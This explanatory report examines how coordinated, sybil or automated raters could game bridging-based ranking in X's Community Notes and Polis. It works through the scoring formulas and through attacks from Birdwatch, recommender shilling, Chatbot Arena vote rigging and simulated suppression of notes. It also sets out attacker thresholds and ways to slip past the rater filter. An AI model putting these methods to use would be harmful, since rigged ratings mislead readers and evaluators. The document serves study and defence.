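# Can coordinated or AI-generated raters game bridging-based ranking?

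## How bridging-based ranking decides what to show

Bridging-based ranking chooses which items an online platform shows based on approval from people who usually disagree with one another, rather than the number of approvals. The largest and most open example is Community Notes on X (formerly Twitter), where volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only when raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful. Meta, TikTok and Google have since launched or tested features based on the same principle.

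A note under a post affects how many people believe and share the post, so some people will want notes to appear or disappear for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Whether they can succeed depends largely on how the system determines who disagrees with whom, which it does from ratings alone.

### Approval across a divide

Most social media feeds rank posts by engagement. In the simplest version, a post rises in someone's feed when similar users like it, regardless of what dissimilar users think. In *Bridging Systems*, Ovadya and Thorburn (2023) contrast this with ranking by "diverse approval", which puts the post that both sides like at the top and the most divisive post at the bottom. They hope this will build understanding and trust between groups that still disagree.

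In a fact-checking tool, bridging-based ranking uses approval from people who usually disagree as a proxy for a note's quality. If both camps find a note helpful, partisan feeling can explain the approval of at most one of them. The proxy can fail because both camps can share a mistake, and an accurate note may never win over the side it embarrasses.

Before Twitter adopted bridging, its Birdwatch pilot, which began in January 2021, displayed the notes with the most Helpful ratings and ignored raters' past behaviour, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026). One early rule, which *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) used as its baseline, required 84% of a note's ratings to be Helpful. Such a rule treats forty Helpful ratings from one political camp the same as forty spread across both. Most raters came across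 the post while using Twitter as usual, so an author's followers were much more likely than other people to rate notes on that author's posts.

Wojcik and colleagues, who built the replacement at Twitter, tested it in surveys where some respondents saw only a misleading post and others saw the post with a note. In the December 2021 wave, with 7,387 people and 38 notes, the notes that passed the 84% rule made readers 22% less likely to agree with the post, and the notes that the bridging algorithm chose made them 41% less likely. Democrats found the bridging notes about three percentage points more helpful than the baseline notes, and Republicans found them about ten points more helpful. The 41% figure should be treated with some caution because the team used the same wave to choose among several candidate algorithms. In the next wave, with 15,935 people, the reduction was 26%, though the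 team had also included notes that scored too low for display. These results are decent evidence that bridging works better than plain voting when raters are honest, but the surveys did not test it with dishonest raters.

### From proposal to display on X

Contributors to Community Notes are ordinary X users with at least six months of activity on the platform, a verified phone number and no record of breaking X's rules. At first, they can only rate notes. Their "rating impact" score rises each time their rating matches the status a note eventually receives, and falls each time it doesn't. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, contributors can propose a note on any post once their score reaches 5. Other users can request a note, and if enough do, X alerts contributors with a strong writing record.

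At first only contributors see a proposed note. They choose which notes to rate, and mark each one Helpful, Somewhat Helpful or Not Helpful. Under the original rules, a note with fewer than five ratings is labeled "Needs More Ratings". Once it has enough ratings, a score above the display threshold, typically 0.40, makes it "Currently Rated Helpful", and it appears beneath the post for everybody. A very low score, originally −0.08 or less, makes it "Currently Rated Not Helpful". A note with a score in between stays at "Needs More Ratings". A displayed note can still disappear if later ratings lower its score, until X locks its status after two weeks.

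Meta began its version on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025 and ended its third-party fact-checking programme in the United States. Meta's *Community Notes*, a help page last updated in September 2026, explicitly rules out majority voting and requires ten ratings from a contributor before any of them count. The feature has fully launched only in the United States and is being tested in 16 Latin American countries. Presser (2025), in *Testing a new feature to enhance content on TikTok*, announced TikTok's counterpart, Footnotes, which is "inspired by" the open-source system and runs alongside professional fact-checkers. TikTok (2025) reported that nearly 80,000 Americans had qualified to contribute by July 2025. YouTube's *Testing new ways to offer viewers more context and information on videos* announced Google's pilot in June 2024. The pilot also used a bridging algorithm but began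 with third-party evaluators as raters, so the public could not vote.

X publishes its scoring code and, after a 48-hour delay, the ratings. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* that neither Meta nor TikTok gives outsiders comparable access. Research on manipulation therefore relies heavily on X. Anyone, including people who want to game the system, can rerun X's scoring and estimate where each rater and note stands.

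### The scoring model

The core of X's code is matrix factorisation, a technique that recommender systems use to predict how a customer will rate a film from the ratings of other customers. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, a joint study by Stanford researchers and X's Community Notes team, set out the model. A Helpful rating counts as 1, Somewhat Helpful as 0.5 and Not Helpful as 0. For rater *u* and note *n*,

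predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The global mean μ is how readily raters call notes helpful in general. The rater intercept iᵤ is how lenient a particular rater is. The note intercept iₙ is the part of a note's approval that neither lenient raters nor shared viewpoint explains. X uses iₙ as the note's helpfulness score and compares it with 0.40.

The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint factor, fᵤ, by the note's, fₙ. Each factor is a number that places the rater or note on a single line of disagreement, with zero in the middle. If the two factors have the same sign, their product is positive and moves the prediction toward approval; if the signs differ, it moves the prediction toward disapproval. If a note's factor is near zero, this term has little effect on its predicted rating, whoever rates it.

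All these numbers come out of one calculation, which looks for the values that make the following quantity, added up over every rating in the dataset, as small as possible:

(actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + iᵤ² + iₙ²) + 0.03 × (fᵤ² + fₙ²)

The squared difference penalises wrong predictions. The other two parts penalise large parameters, which stops a handful of ratings from having too much influence on the fit. Wojcik and colleagues set the penalty on intercepts five times as high as the penalty on factors because they thought it worse to publish a bad note than to miss a good one. With those weights, the calculation explains as much as it can by viewpoint, and the note intercept mostly captures what viewpoint cannot explain.

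The algorithm isn't given anyone's party affiliation. It places raters who approve of the same notes near each other on the line, and in practice the line usually matches political orientation. An account's viewpoint factor is thus a summary only of how that account has rated. When Wojcik and colleagues added a second dimension, the error on ratings they had held back fell only from 0.076 to 0.073. X still uses one dimension, and Selvam and colleagues warn that with more, the algorithm might start to bridge differences in tone or humour.

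Truong and colleagues report that a note's viewpoint factor must also be smaller than 0.5 in absolute value, so a strongly slanted note fails even with a high intercept. The original system fitted the model twice. Between the two fits, it dropped raters whose early ratings had matched fewer than 66% of the provisional verdicts, along with writers of poorly received notes. These filters removed about half of all raters and ratings.

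### Three notes with ten ratings each

Small cases show how the viewpoint term accounts for one-sided support. Suppose the rater parameters are fixed, with μ and every iᵤ at 0.17, the values Selvam and colleagues assume. A Helpful rating then leaves 1 − 0.34 = 0.66 for the note's own parameters to explain, and a Not Helpful rating leaves −0.34.

The last step is to fit a straight line to ten points, with the raters' viewpoint factors on the horizontal axis and these leftovers on the vertical axis. The slope is the note's viewpoint factor, and the line's height where viewpoint is zero is the note intercept. The penalties, scaled here to the note's own ten ratings, pull both towards zero.

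| Ten ratings | Share Helpful | Note's viewpoint factor | Note intercept | Above 0.40? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Helpful, all from raters at −0.5 | 100% | −0.69 | 0.28 | No |
| Five Helpful from raters at −0.5, five Helpful from raters at +0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0.57 | Yes |
| Eight Helpful from raters at −0.5, two Not Helpful from raters at +0.5 | 80% | −0.88 | 0.17 | No |

When all ten raters are at −0.5, the line can match their approval by rising as a whole or by tilting. Tilting to gain an amount *c* at −0.5 requires a slope of −2*c*, which adds a penalty of 0.03 × 4*c*² = 0.12*c*². Raising the whole line by *c* adds 0.15*c*². Because the penalty for tilting is slightly smaller, viewpoint accounts for 0.34 of the 0.66 and the note intercept for 0.28, and the rest goes unexplained. With five raters on each side, a tilt would raise the line on one side by as much as it lowered it on the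 other, so the line stays flat and the intercept has to account for all the approval. Without a viewpoint term, the unanimous one-sided note would also have scored 0.57, and the note with two objectors would have scored 0.40.

The discount depends on how far the approving raters' viewpoint factors are from zero. Ten Helpful ratings from raters at −1 give a note an intercept of only 0.11. Ten from raters at −0.2 give it an intercept of 0.49, which passes, and a viewpoint factor of −0.49, which just passes. So under the core formula, unanimous approval from mildly one-sided raters can be enough, even without support from an opposing camp. X has since added a separate safeguard that requires Helpful ratings from both sides of zero.

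X's live scorer also gives notes with few ratings lower scores than this example suggests. It scales the penalties to the average number of ratings per note across the dataset, regardless of how many ratings the note itself has. In January 2025, the average over all notes was about 69. With that average, the evenly supported note would score roughly 0.33 and would need about sixteen Helpful ratings, split between the two sides, to pass the threshold.

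### How many notes get through

Selvam and colleagues analysed the public dataset from late January 2025, which holds 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. Although 59.7% of the ratings were Helpful, only 7.9% of the notes had reached Helpful status. Another 4.0% had the status Not Helpful, and the remaining 88.1% were labelled as needing more ratings. That label covers both notes that hardly anyone has rated and notes on which many raters disagreed.

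Notes are also shown less often than they used to be. Truong and colleagues report that 13.1% of notes reached Helpful status in March 2024, the best month, but only 8.2% did in May 2025. They also cite an average wait of 26 hours before a successful note appears. At Meta, about 6% of notes are published. With so few notes qualifying and so many undecided, a modest number of ratings can determine whether a note already close to the threshold is shown.

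### Polis, which multiplies across groups

Community Notes places people along a continuous line, while Polis, an open-source tool for public consultation, sorts them into groups. Polis participants write short statements and vote agree, disagree or pass on each other's statements. Taiwan's vTaiwan platform used Polis to discuss the regulation of Uber.

Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe what the software does with the votes. It leaves out participants with fewer than seven, compresses the table of votes into a two-dimensional map, and divides the people on that map into two to five opinion groups. For each group it then estimates the chance that a member agrees with a given statement:

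(1 + number who agree) / (2 + number who vote)

Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator sets each group's estimate at one half when nobody has voted and keeps a few early votes from pushing it to an extreme. The statement's score is the product of these estimates across all groups.

Suppose one group has 898 voters and another has 98. A statement supported by everyone in the large group and nine people in the small one has 91% support overall, but it scores 0.999 × 0.10, or about 0.10. A statement supported by three quarters of each group has only 75% support overall but scores 0.56. The makers of Polis intend this result. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* describes the measure as a guard against the tyranny of the majority, because one small group united in opposition can keep a statement from scoring high.

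*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a score is the product of the groups' approval rates, a vote in a smaller group counts for more. Suppose 70 people belong to one group and 30 to another, and 60 of the 100 approve of a statement. If both groups approve at a rate of 60%, the score is 0.36. If all 30 members of the small group approve but only 30 of the 70 in the large one do, the score rises to 0.43. A fake participant placed in the small group has the same extra influence as a real one. Remesh, a similar platform, uses the lowest group's approval rate instead of the product and usually fixes the groups in advance, for example Israelis and Palestinians. Polis has to find its groups from the votes, and the Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that scores can vary a good deal depending on which groups Polis finds.

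Blair and colleagues argue that relying on any single division of the participants can miss other lines along which people disagree. They propose scoring a statement by checking how well it does among both the supporters and the opponents of every other statement, then averaging the results. In their experiments, these scores held up much better than Polis's when votes were missing.

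## What counts as gaming, and what fake ratings did to earlier systems

Suppose a note is just above the display threshold. Within an hour, ten accounts on the same side of the viewpoint scale rate it Not Helpful, and it disappears. X's public data would show the ratings, their times and a pseudonym for each account, but not whether ten partisans acted independently or one person controlled all ten accounts.

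### Five explanations for the same ten ratings

| Explanation | Behind the ten accounts | Do the ratings report an opinion of the note? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest bias | Ten people acting separately | Yes, but one that politics has shaped |
| Strategic rating by individuals | Ten people acting separately | No, each wants the note gone |
| Coordination among real people | Ten people with a common plan | Some may |
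| Sybil accounts | One person or organisation | At most one opinion, counted ten times |
| Automated accounts | Software, with one operator or several | Depends on the operator's instructions |

Honest bias is common. *Characterizing and Predicting Social Correction on Twitter* (2023) cites an analysis by Allen and colleagues of early Birdwatch data, in which users were more likely to rate a note unhelpful if its writer was from the other political side. The viewpoint factor is meant to discount this bias. A strategic rater may mark a note Not Helpful because it embarrasses an ally, even if they think it is accurate, and can do this alone.

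Sybil accounts and automated accounts overlap, but they are different problems. Sybils are a group of accounts under one controller. Kumar (2023), in *Advances in AI for web integrity, equity, and well-being*, uses Wikipedia's word for them, "sockpuppets". In an automated account, software chooses the ratings. One person can run fifty sybil accounts by hand, and a single automated account might rate notes as carefully as any volunteer.

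The bridging score is calculated without regard to any of these differences. If ten ratings come from one side, the viewpoint term absorbs part of their effect whatever the raters' motive. The differences do matter for the defences around the score. An identity check could expose one person with ten accounts but would pass ten real partisans, and software that looks for accounts rating in step could flag a group of friends.

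Gaming can reasonably mean either rating a note to change the outcome regardless of one's opinion of it, or making one party's ratings look like those of several people. By this definition, honest bias is not gaming, even if its results are unfair. Someone who votes sincerely from two accounts is gaming the system, because the second rating makes it look as if another person agrees.

### Fans, volunteers and X's own rules

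ActiveFence, a company that sells online safety tools, describes an influential user who posted misleading financial claims and received a note citing credible sources. The user told followers, "This community note is literally just a flat-out lie. Please rate it accordingly." Fans who comply are real people, so no identity check would exclude them. They are also coordinated raters, because the appeal determined which note they rated and when. Those who vote out of loyalty instead of reporting their opinion are strategic raters too, but their ratings look identical to those of fans who read the note, follow its sources and disagree.

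Ratings from a party's volunteers are harder to classify when the volunteers sincerely agree. Each of them would have rated the note the same way after finding it alone, so none of the ratings is false. But contributors choose which notes to rate, and if the party circulates a list, more of its volunteers will rate those notes than would have found them through ordinary browsing. This coordination falls outside the definition of gaming above, although the scoring model receives the same numbers as it would from a dishonest campaign.

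Some organisation among contributors is ordinary. *The Collaborative Practices and Motivations of Online Communities* (2024), a study based on interviews with eight volunteers who respond to misinformation, covers a Discord server for regular Community Notes contributors. Comparing sources there could well improve their notes, but the server would also make it easy to coordinate their ratings.

Some people who complain about coordinated rating also recommend it. *The Dark Side of X's Fact-Checking*, published by the Indian news outlet The Mooknayak, accuses organised groups of hijacking notes, then advises readers to have their own networks rate offending notes unhelpful. It also says the algorithm will remove a note once negative ratings outweigh positive ones. That would be true of majority voting, but bridging does not simply compare the two totals.

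X's rules don't clearly settle these cases. Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note* (2023) reproduces a contributor's note quoting the platform's manipulation policy, which allowed "coordinating with others to express ideas, viewpoints, support, or opposition towards a cause" as long as nobody broke another rule. The fans and the volunteers could both argue that they were only expressing opposition. But Selvam and colleagues warn that coordinated manipulation violates X's rules and may lead to suspension.

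### Raising, blocking and degrading

*Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) describes three aims an attacker might have. A "push" attack makes a system recommend an item more often, and a "nuke" attack makes it recommend the item less. The third aim is to make recommendations worse overall so that users lose trust in the system and leave, perhaps for a competitor.

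All three have equivalents in Community Notes. Someone might raise a bad note above the display threshold, or block a good one by keeping it below the threshold or pushing it back below before its status locks. Someone who dislikes fact-checking altogether might try to degrade the system until readers stop believing any note. A defence against one aim can help another. A higher threshold, for example, makes it harder to get a bad note displayed but easier to block a good one.

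Truong and colleagues make a similar distinction in their simulations. Their "indiscriminate" bad raters act separately and mark down any note they think is good enough to publish, which degrades the whole system. Their coordinated bad raters mark down only the good notes that lean in a particular political direction.

### The case that bridging resists gaming

Defenders of bridging can argue that it makes a bad note more expensive to raise than plain vote counting does. The argument needs three premises:

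1. Attackers can cheaply supply volume.
2. Volume from one side does not raise a note's score.
3. A credible position on the other side is costly to acquire.

Most people would agree that ratings are easy to produce in large numbers. X's entry requirements make contributor accounts harder to create, but an influencer with devoted followers doesn't need to create any. Where people can create new identities with no effort or expense, impossibility results limit what any scoring rule can guarantee.

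The scoring model limits how much one-sided volume can raise a note's intercept. Ten Helpful ratings from raters at −0.5 gave a note an intercept of 0.28 when the penalties were scaled to the note's own ratings, and a thousand such ratings give the same result because the penalties grow in proportion. X's live scorer keeps the penalties fixed as a note gathers ratings, so extra volume has some effect there, but the intercept cannot exceed about 0.29. The same thousand ratings would overwhelm a system that counts votes.

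This result holds only if the raters are far enough from the middle of the line, because approval from mildly one-sided raters can raise a note above 0.40 under the core formula. The calculation also treats every rater's position as fixed, but a large enough group of new raters could shift everyone else's fitted positions.

The argument depends mostly on how hard it is for an account to be placed on the other side. The account has to rate many notes as that side's members would, which takes time and some knowledge of what each camp finds persuasive. Selvam and colleagues therefore accept that agreement is harder to forge than volume. But the algorithm infers a rater's viewpoint only from past ratings, which X publishes for anyone to study. Selvam and colleagues tested the argument by simulating accounts that try to build such positions and then produce synthetic consensus, in which one party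 controls what appears to be agreement across viewpoints.

Even if every premise holds, the argument covers only attempts to promote a note. Blocking a note requires disagreement, which raters on one side can create without pretending to be on the other. The simulations by Truong and colleagues are relevant to blocking.

### Fake profiles in recommender systems

Recommender systems faced fake ratings long before Community Notes, because sellers have an obvious reason to manipulate them. Lam and Riedl mention that Sony Pictures admitted in 2001 to promoting films with quotes from invented critics. A fake user profile promotes an item in a similar way, by giving it a high rating while rating other items plausibly enough to look like a real customer's profile.

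Lam and Riedl tested such profiles on 999,799 ratings, from 1 to 5, that 7,463 users of the MovieLens site had given to 3,404 films. They chose 22 target films, ranging from one with no ratings to one with 2,654, and added 25, 50 or 100 fake users. Each fake user gave the targets the highest or lowest rating and rated all the other films. "RandomBots" drew those other ratings from a bell curve around 3.6, the site-wide average. "AverageBots" drew them around each film's own average, so an attacker needed more information to use them.

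The two recommender methods in the test predict ratings differently. The user-based method relies on the 20 people whose tastes most resemble the customer's. The item-based method uses the customer's own ratings of the 20 most similar films. With 100 fake users, about 1.3% of the real user base, Lam and Riedl obtained these results:

| Attack | Shift in the intended direction, user-based | Shift in the intended direction, item-based | Change in top-40 appearances, user-based | Change in top-40 appearances, item-based |
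|---|---|---|---|---|
| RandomBots, push | 0.83 points | 0.07 points | +1,649% | +229% |
| AverageBots, push | 1.30 points | 0.47 points | +1,918% | +117% |
| RandomBots, nuke | 0.76 points | −0.09 points | −32% | +333% |
| AverageBots, nuke | 0.96 points | 0.36 points | −75% | −71% |

Before the attack, a user's top-40 list from the user-based method contained on average 0.57 of the 22 target films. After 100 AverageBots pushed them, it contained about 11.5. Even 25 AverageBots raised the films' predicted ratings by more than a point. Pushes affected the item-based method much less. One attempt to make films appear less often under that method made them appear more often, and Lam and Riedl could not explain why.

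The attacks raised the recommender's average prediction error, the usual measure of its accuracy, by at most 0.023 points, so an operator watching only that number could easily miss an attack on a few films. These bots would still have been easy to catch, because hardly any real person rates every film on a site, but Lam and Riedl expected real attackers to be subtler.

They advised operators to prefer the item-based method. But in *Toward trustworthy recommender systems* (2007), Mobasher and colleagues found in simulations that both methods were highly vulnerable to attacks suited to them, although hybrid methods might be more robust. By then researchers had added two types of profile to the random and average ones. A bandwagon profile contains top ratings for a few very popular items, so it resembles many customers and takes no inside knowledge to build. A segment profile contains high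 ratings for items loved by one group, such as horror fans, and low ratings for other items, so that the system recommends the target item to that group in particular.

Matrix factorisation, the technique behind Community Notes, doesn't compare neighbours directly, but it is still vulnerable to fake ratings. The calculation minimises a sum that includes every fake rating, so each one can change an item's fitted parameters and therefore the predictions for real users. In what researchers call data poisoning, an attacker who can simulate the fit can search for the ratings that move the target furthest, instead of using a standard profile.

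Kumar describes an experiment on several newer deep-learning recommenders in which inserting, deleting or replacing one interaction among millions drastically altered the lists shown to all users. Because the changes were random, the experiment shows that these recommenders are unstable, not that someone can control what they recommend. An attacker could still exploit the instability to make recommendations worse.

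Kumar also reports an early attack with machine-written text. His group trained a generator to write posts that would disguise a bad account from detection software, including TIES, a model used at Facebook. Adding these posts to an account's history fooled TIES 26% of the time on average. This suggests that defenders who identify bad accounts by their past behaviour can be fooled, although the attack involved posts, not ratings.

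Nearly all of this evidence comes from experiments. Seminario notes in a dissertation on recommender attacks that researchers had worked with laboratory models of malicious users because nobody had studied the attacks "in the wild". Lam and Riedl began their work partly because a long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were shilling new films. They looked hard for signs of it and found none.

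### Majority voting on Birdwatch

Fake accounts could easily sway ratings under Birdwatch's early rules, because most notes had few honest ratings to outweigh. In February 2021, when the pilot had slightly more than 1,000 users, a note needed five ratings to qualify for the "rated helpful" tab, Poynter (2021) reported. Of nearly 2,700 notes, 126 met this new standard.

Raising a note took few accounts under a rule of this kind. If the rule required at least five ratings, with 84% of them Helpful, five accounts could raise a note that nobody else had rated. Each honest Not Helpful rating increased the number of Helpful ratings needed by 5.25, so a note with four honest objectors needed 21 supporters. All 21 could belong to the same camp, or be accounts run by one person.

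Mujumdar and Kumar (2021) found in *HawkEye* that an attacker could promote any note to near the top of Birdwatch's ranking with only a few fake accounts. Their alternative, also called HawkEye, calculates quality scores recursively from the whole network of users, notes and tweets. It also smooths the scores of users and tweets with little history, so that a handful of ratings cannot make them extreme. It resisted the attack better than Birdwatch did and was better at telling accurate tweets from misleading ones. The test set was small, with 500 annotated tweets from January to April 2021, according to *Modeling and Mitigating Online Misinformation* (2023).

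Twitter changed how it calculated note statuses in February 2022, according to *Unpacking polarization*. Selvam and colleagues consider the Birdwatch findings inapplicable to the bridging algorithm, and they are right about the specific attack, which needed only volume. The attack is still a useful baseline, because claiming that bridging resists gaming implies that it improves on a system that a few accounts could beat.

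### Vote rigging on chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models, also tried to ensure that casting many votes would not be enough to manipulate its ranking. A user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote and combines the votes into a ranking. Someone who wants to promote a particular model must therefore recognise it before voting.

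Huang, Nasr and colleagues, in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), showed that this was not much of an obstacle. They trained a simple classifier on which words appeared in answers from 22 models. With well-chosen questions, it identified a target model more than 95% of the time. They then used about 1.7 million historical votes to simulate attacks in which the attacker voted only when the classifier identified the target.

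An attacker needed 696 votes to move an experimental version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro from second place to first, although the model already had 20,071 votes. Moving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth to first took 3,127 votes. Near the bottom of the table, where models had fewer votes, 381 were enough to raise one model four places. The attacker also had to go through many conversations in which the target model never appeared, about 45,000 for the Gemini attack and 206,000 for the Claude attack.

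Huang and colleagues express the cost as a sum:

total cost = (number of accounts × cost per account) + (number of actions × cost per action) + cost of the classifier

With no defences, an attacker could do everything from one account, and the attack would cost roughly the $440 needed to build the classifier. Logins raise the cost of each account, limits on activity raise the number of accounts an attacker needs, and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop bots) raise the cost of each action. Chatbot Arena already had bot detection and rate limits and was adding logins and further checks. At the time, its operators knew of no real attempt to manipulate the ranking.

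The researchers also tried to catch attackers by comparing their votes with those of ordinary users. This worked when attackers voted at random on pairs that did not include the target, but failed when they followed the published ranking on those pairs, because their votes then looked normal. Publishing a slightly scrambled ranking made these attackers detectable again but also made the leaderboard less accurate for readers.

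Keeping models anonymous on Chatbot Arena serves a similar purpose to the viewpoint factor in bridging. Both are supposed to stop an attacker from turning votes directly into rank. The researchers overcame the anonymity by studying material that anyone could collect. This gives some reason to doubt that it is hard for an attacker to acquire a position on the other side of the viewpoint divide. The evidence is limited, though, because recognising a chatbot's style is a different task from rating convincingly as a member of a political camp.

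### What carries over to Community Notes

A recommender makes a separate prediction for each customer, so a fake profile may affect some customers much more than others. Community Notes uses the note intercept as a single score for everybody, so a successful attack affects every reader of the post. The attack also has to take a different form, because imitating one group, as a segment profile does, produces the one-sided support that the viewpoint term discounts. Selvam and colleagues therefore think an attacker would be less interested in promoting a single item than in cultivating accounts that could fake agreement on many notes.

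Lam and Riedl's bots could rate the entire film catalogue as soon as they joined. In Community Notes, by contrast, attackers can influence only new notes, since X locks a note's status after two weeks. This protects old decisions, but the earlier systems were weakest on new items. In the user-based recommender, the number of ratings a film already had accounted for 87% of the variation in how far AverageBots could push it up the lists. Films with few ratings moved most, and every note starts with no ratings. Lam and Riedl suggested seeding new items with ratings from a trusted source, such as professional critics. Google's YouTube pilot did something similar by starting with third-party evaluators as raters.

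Attackers on X also have far more information. AverageBots used only each film's average rating, and that increased the shift in the user-based push from 0.83 to 1.30 points. An attacker can use X's published code and ratings to target Community Notes, whereas Netflix and Amazon reveal much less about their recommenders. The 48-hour delay hides the latest ratings on a new note, so an attacker has to estimate its current score. The delay probably does little to hide how each camp tends to rate, because years of earlier ratings are already public.

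## Blocking helpful notes by voting them down

A note needs approval from both sides of the viewpoint line before it appears, so either side can block it by withholding its own.

In the earlier example, a note with five Helpful ratings from raters at −0.5 and five from raters at +0.5 had an intercept of 0.57. Under the same simplified penalties, adding four Not Helpful ratings from raters at +0.5 lowers it to 0.37, below the display threshold. One-sided Helpful votes can't get a polarizing note displayed. A note with five Helpful ratings from raters at −0.5 and five Not Helpful ratings from raters at +0.5 has an intercept of 0.14, and no number of further Helpful ratings from raters at −0.5 will raise it above about 0.28.

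The viewpoint term protects a good note only slightly. All four objectors are on one side, so the fitted line tilts and part of their objection counts as partisan. Three objectors with viewpoints in the middle would have been enough to block the note.

A note can be blocked without anyone voting it down. *Two Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the divisions in Community Notes ratings, finds that the smallest language communities lose notes because they lack the raters needed to reach agreement. Selvam and colleagues calculate that a handful of well-chosen ratings could also take down many notes already on display.

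These examples concern single notes and treat every rater's position as fixed. Truong and colleagues simulated dishonest raters to find out what they could do to the whole system.

### A simulation with known answers

Nobody knows the true quality of the notes on X or which of its raters are honest, so Truong and colleagues assigned both in a simulation and ran X's open-source code on the resulting ratings. Each simulated dataset had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and 1,839,726 ratings. The number of ratings per note and per rater followed the pattern in X's public data from June 2025, leaving out notes with fewer than five ratings and raters with fewer than ten.

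Each simulated note had a true helpfulness and viewpoint, and each rater had a true leniency and viewpoint. An honest rater judged a note by adding the same terms as the scoring model, using these true values and a constant of 0.17. If the total was 0.6, the rater marked the note Helpful about 95% of the time. At 0.4, the rater marked it Not Helpful about 95% of the time, and at 0.5 all three ratings were equally likely. These settings reproduced the mix of ratings on X.

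The indiscriminate bad raters gave honest ratings to notes with a true helpfulness below 0.40. For better notes, they swapped the probabilities of Helpful and Not Helpful, either every time or in a set share of cases. The coordinated raters did the same, but only for good notes that leaned in one chosen direction. They coordinated only by sharing this target, not by picking out particular notes or timing their votes.

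Truong and colleagues counted a note as truly helpful if its true helpfulness was above 0.40 and its true viewpoint was within 0.5 of zero, the same test the code applies to its own estimates. This let them measure two kinds of error. The suppression rate is the share of helpful notes that the algorithm fails to publish, and the pollution rate is the share of published notes that are unhelpful. If there are 100 helpful notes, and the algorithm publishes 60 of them along with 40 unhelpful ones, both rates are 40%.

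### What the simulated raters did to the notes

| Simulated raters | Suppression rate | Pollution rate |
|---|---|---|
| All honest, each rating every note | 1.3% | 7.0% |
| All honest, realistic number of ratings, no polarisation | 30–40% | 30–40% |
| All honest, leniency varying widely | Above 80% | Lower than with similar leniency |
| All honest, notes highly polarised | Above 40% | Almost 80% |
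| Indiscriminate bad raters | 100% at about 12% of raters | 100% at about 12% of raters |
| Coordinated bad raters, targeted notes | 100% at about 20% of raters | 100% at about 25% of raters |
| Coordinated bad raters, other notes | Unchanged | Largely unchanged |

The algorithm worked very well when each of 2,000 honest raters rated each of 2,000 notes. With a realistic number of ratings, it suppressed a large share of the good notes even when all the raters were honest. Truong and colleagues report that suppression was consistently above 40% across their honest scenarios, although in their discussion they give both error rates as 30–40% in the baseline without polarisation.

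Some of this error occurs because the simulated raters disagree so little about good notes. Under the baseline settings, about 5% of honest raters are harsh enough to object to a neutral note with a true helpfulness of 0.40, and about 2% would object to one at 0.50. Detecting that difference is possible with two thousand ratings but usually not with a few dozen. Published notes were on average only about 1% less helpful than the notes that should have been published, which suggests that most of the unhelpful notes that were published were almost helpful enough.

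Both error rates rose when honest raters mostly rated notes from their own side and fell when they mostly rated notes from the other side. The fall is expected in a system designed to find agreement between opposing sides.

The algorithm suddenly stopped publishing truly helpful notes once indiscriminate bad raters who swapped their ratings every time made up about 12% of the population. Bad raters who swapped their ratings only about 70% of the time had to exceed 20% of the population to have the same effect. In both cases, the bad raters did not need to coordinate.

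The coordinated raters caused a more selective failure. They began to suppress more of the notes they targeted once they made up about 5% of raters, and suppression was complete at about 20%. The share of targeted notes that the algorithm published fell from around 20% to around 1%, while notes leaning the other way appeared slightly more often. A faction making up about 20% of raters could therefore block corrections of its own side and leave corrections of its opponents in place.

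The coordinated group had to be larger, probably because of the viewpoint term. Raters who vote down good notes from only one side resemble partisans, so the model discounts part of their objection. When raters vote down good notes from both sides, the model counts the objection against the notes themselves, because that pattern doesn't fit any position on the viewpoint line.

A rough calculation suggests why about 20% of raters is enough to block a note. With average raters and the simplified penalties used above, a note with even support across viewpoints needs about 80% Helpful ratings to score 0.40. If a fifth of its raters always object, it can reach at most 80%, even when every honest rater approves. For such notes, the share of objectors needed to block a note is about as small under bridging as under Birdwatch's early rule, which required 84% Helpful ratings.

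The main damage in the simulation was the loss of good notes, not a takeover by false ones, despite a pollution rate of 100%. Bad raters honestly rated notes just below the 0.40 helpfulness threshold, so mediocre notes kept their support while good ones lost it. With 25% coordinated raters, the targeted notes that still appeared were 55% less helpful than those that should have appeared. Their average true helpfulness was about 0.34, just under the threshold.

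All these collapse points assume that raters are unpolarised and choose which notes to rate without regard to side. Truong and colleagues also varied both conditions and measured the share of coordinated raters needed to suppress 90% of the targeted notes. This share ranged from 5% to 19%. It fell when raters were polarised or mostly rated their own side's notes. It also fell when they mostly rated the other side's notes, even though that habit had reduced errors among honest raters.

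### The helpfulness filter

X does check raters' records between its two fits of the model, and drops the unreliable ones. Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, a page from X's documentation, gives the formula for the check:

rater helpfulness = (s − 10h) / t

Here *t* is the number of "valid" ratings someone has made, and *s* is how many of them matched the note's final verdict, Helpful or Not Helpful. The penalty term *h* counts notes that the person rated Helpful but other raters overwhelmingly tagged as harassment or abuse. A rater needs a score of at least 0.66 and at least ten ratings in total.

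A rating is valid only if the rater could not have known the verdict. It must come within 48 hours of the note's creation, before X releases the ratings, and before the note receives its first verdict. The note must also eventually reach a verdict, so ratings on notes that stay at "Needs More Ratings" don't count towards the score. This helps people who block notes.

Suppose a bad rater has made 30 valid ratings. Eighteen match the verdict, and the other twelve are Not Helpful ratings on good notes that X later published. The score is 18/30, or 0.60, and the filter removes the rater. If the rater and others like them had kept six of those twelve notes at "Needs More Ratings", those six ratings would not count, the score would be 18/24, or 0.75, and the rater would stay. If they had voted the six notes down to Not Helpful, the six ratings would have counted as correct, and the score would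 be 24/30, or 0.80.

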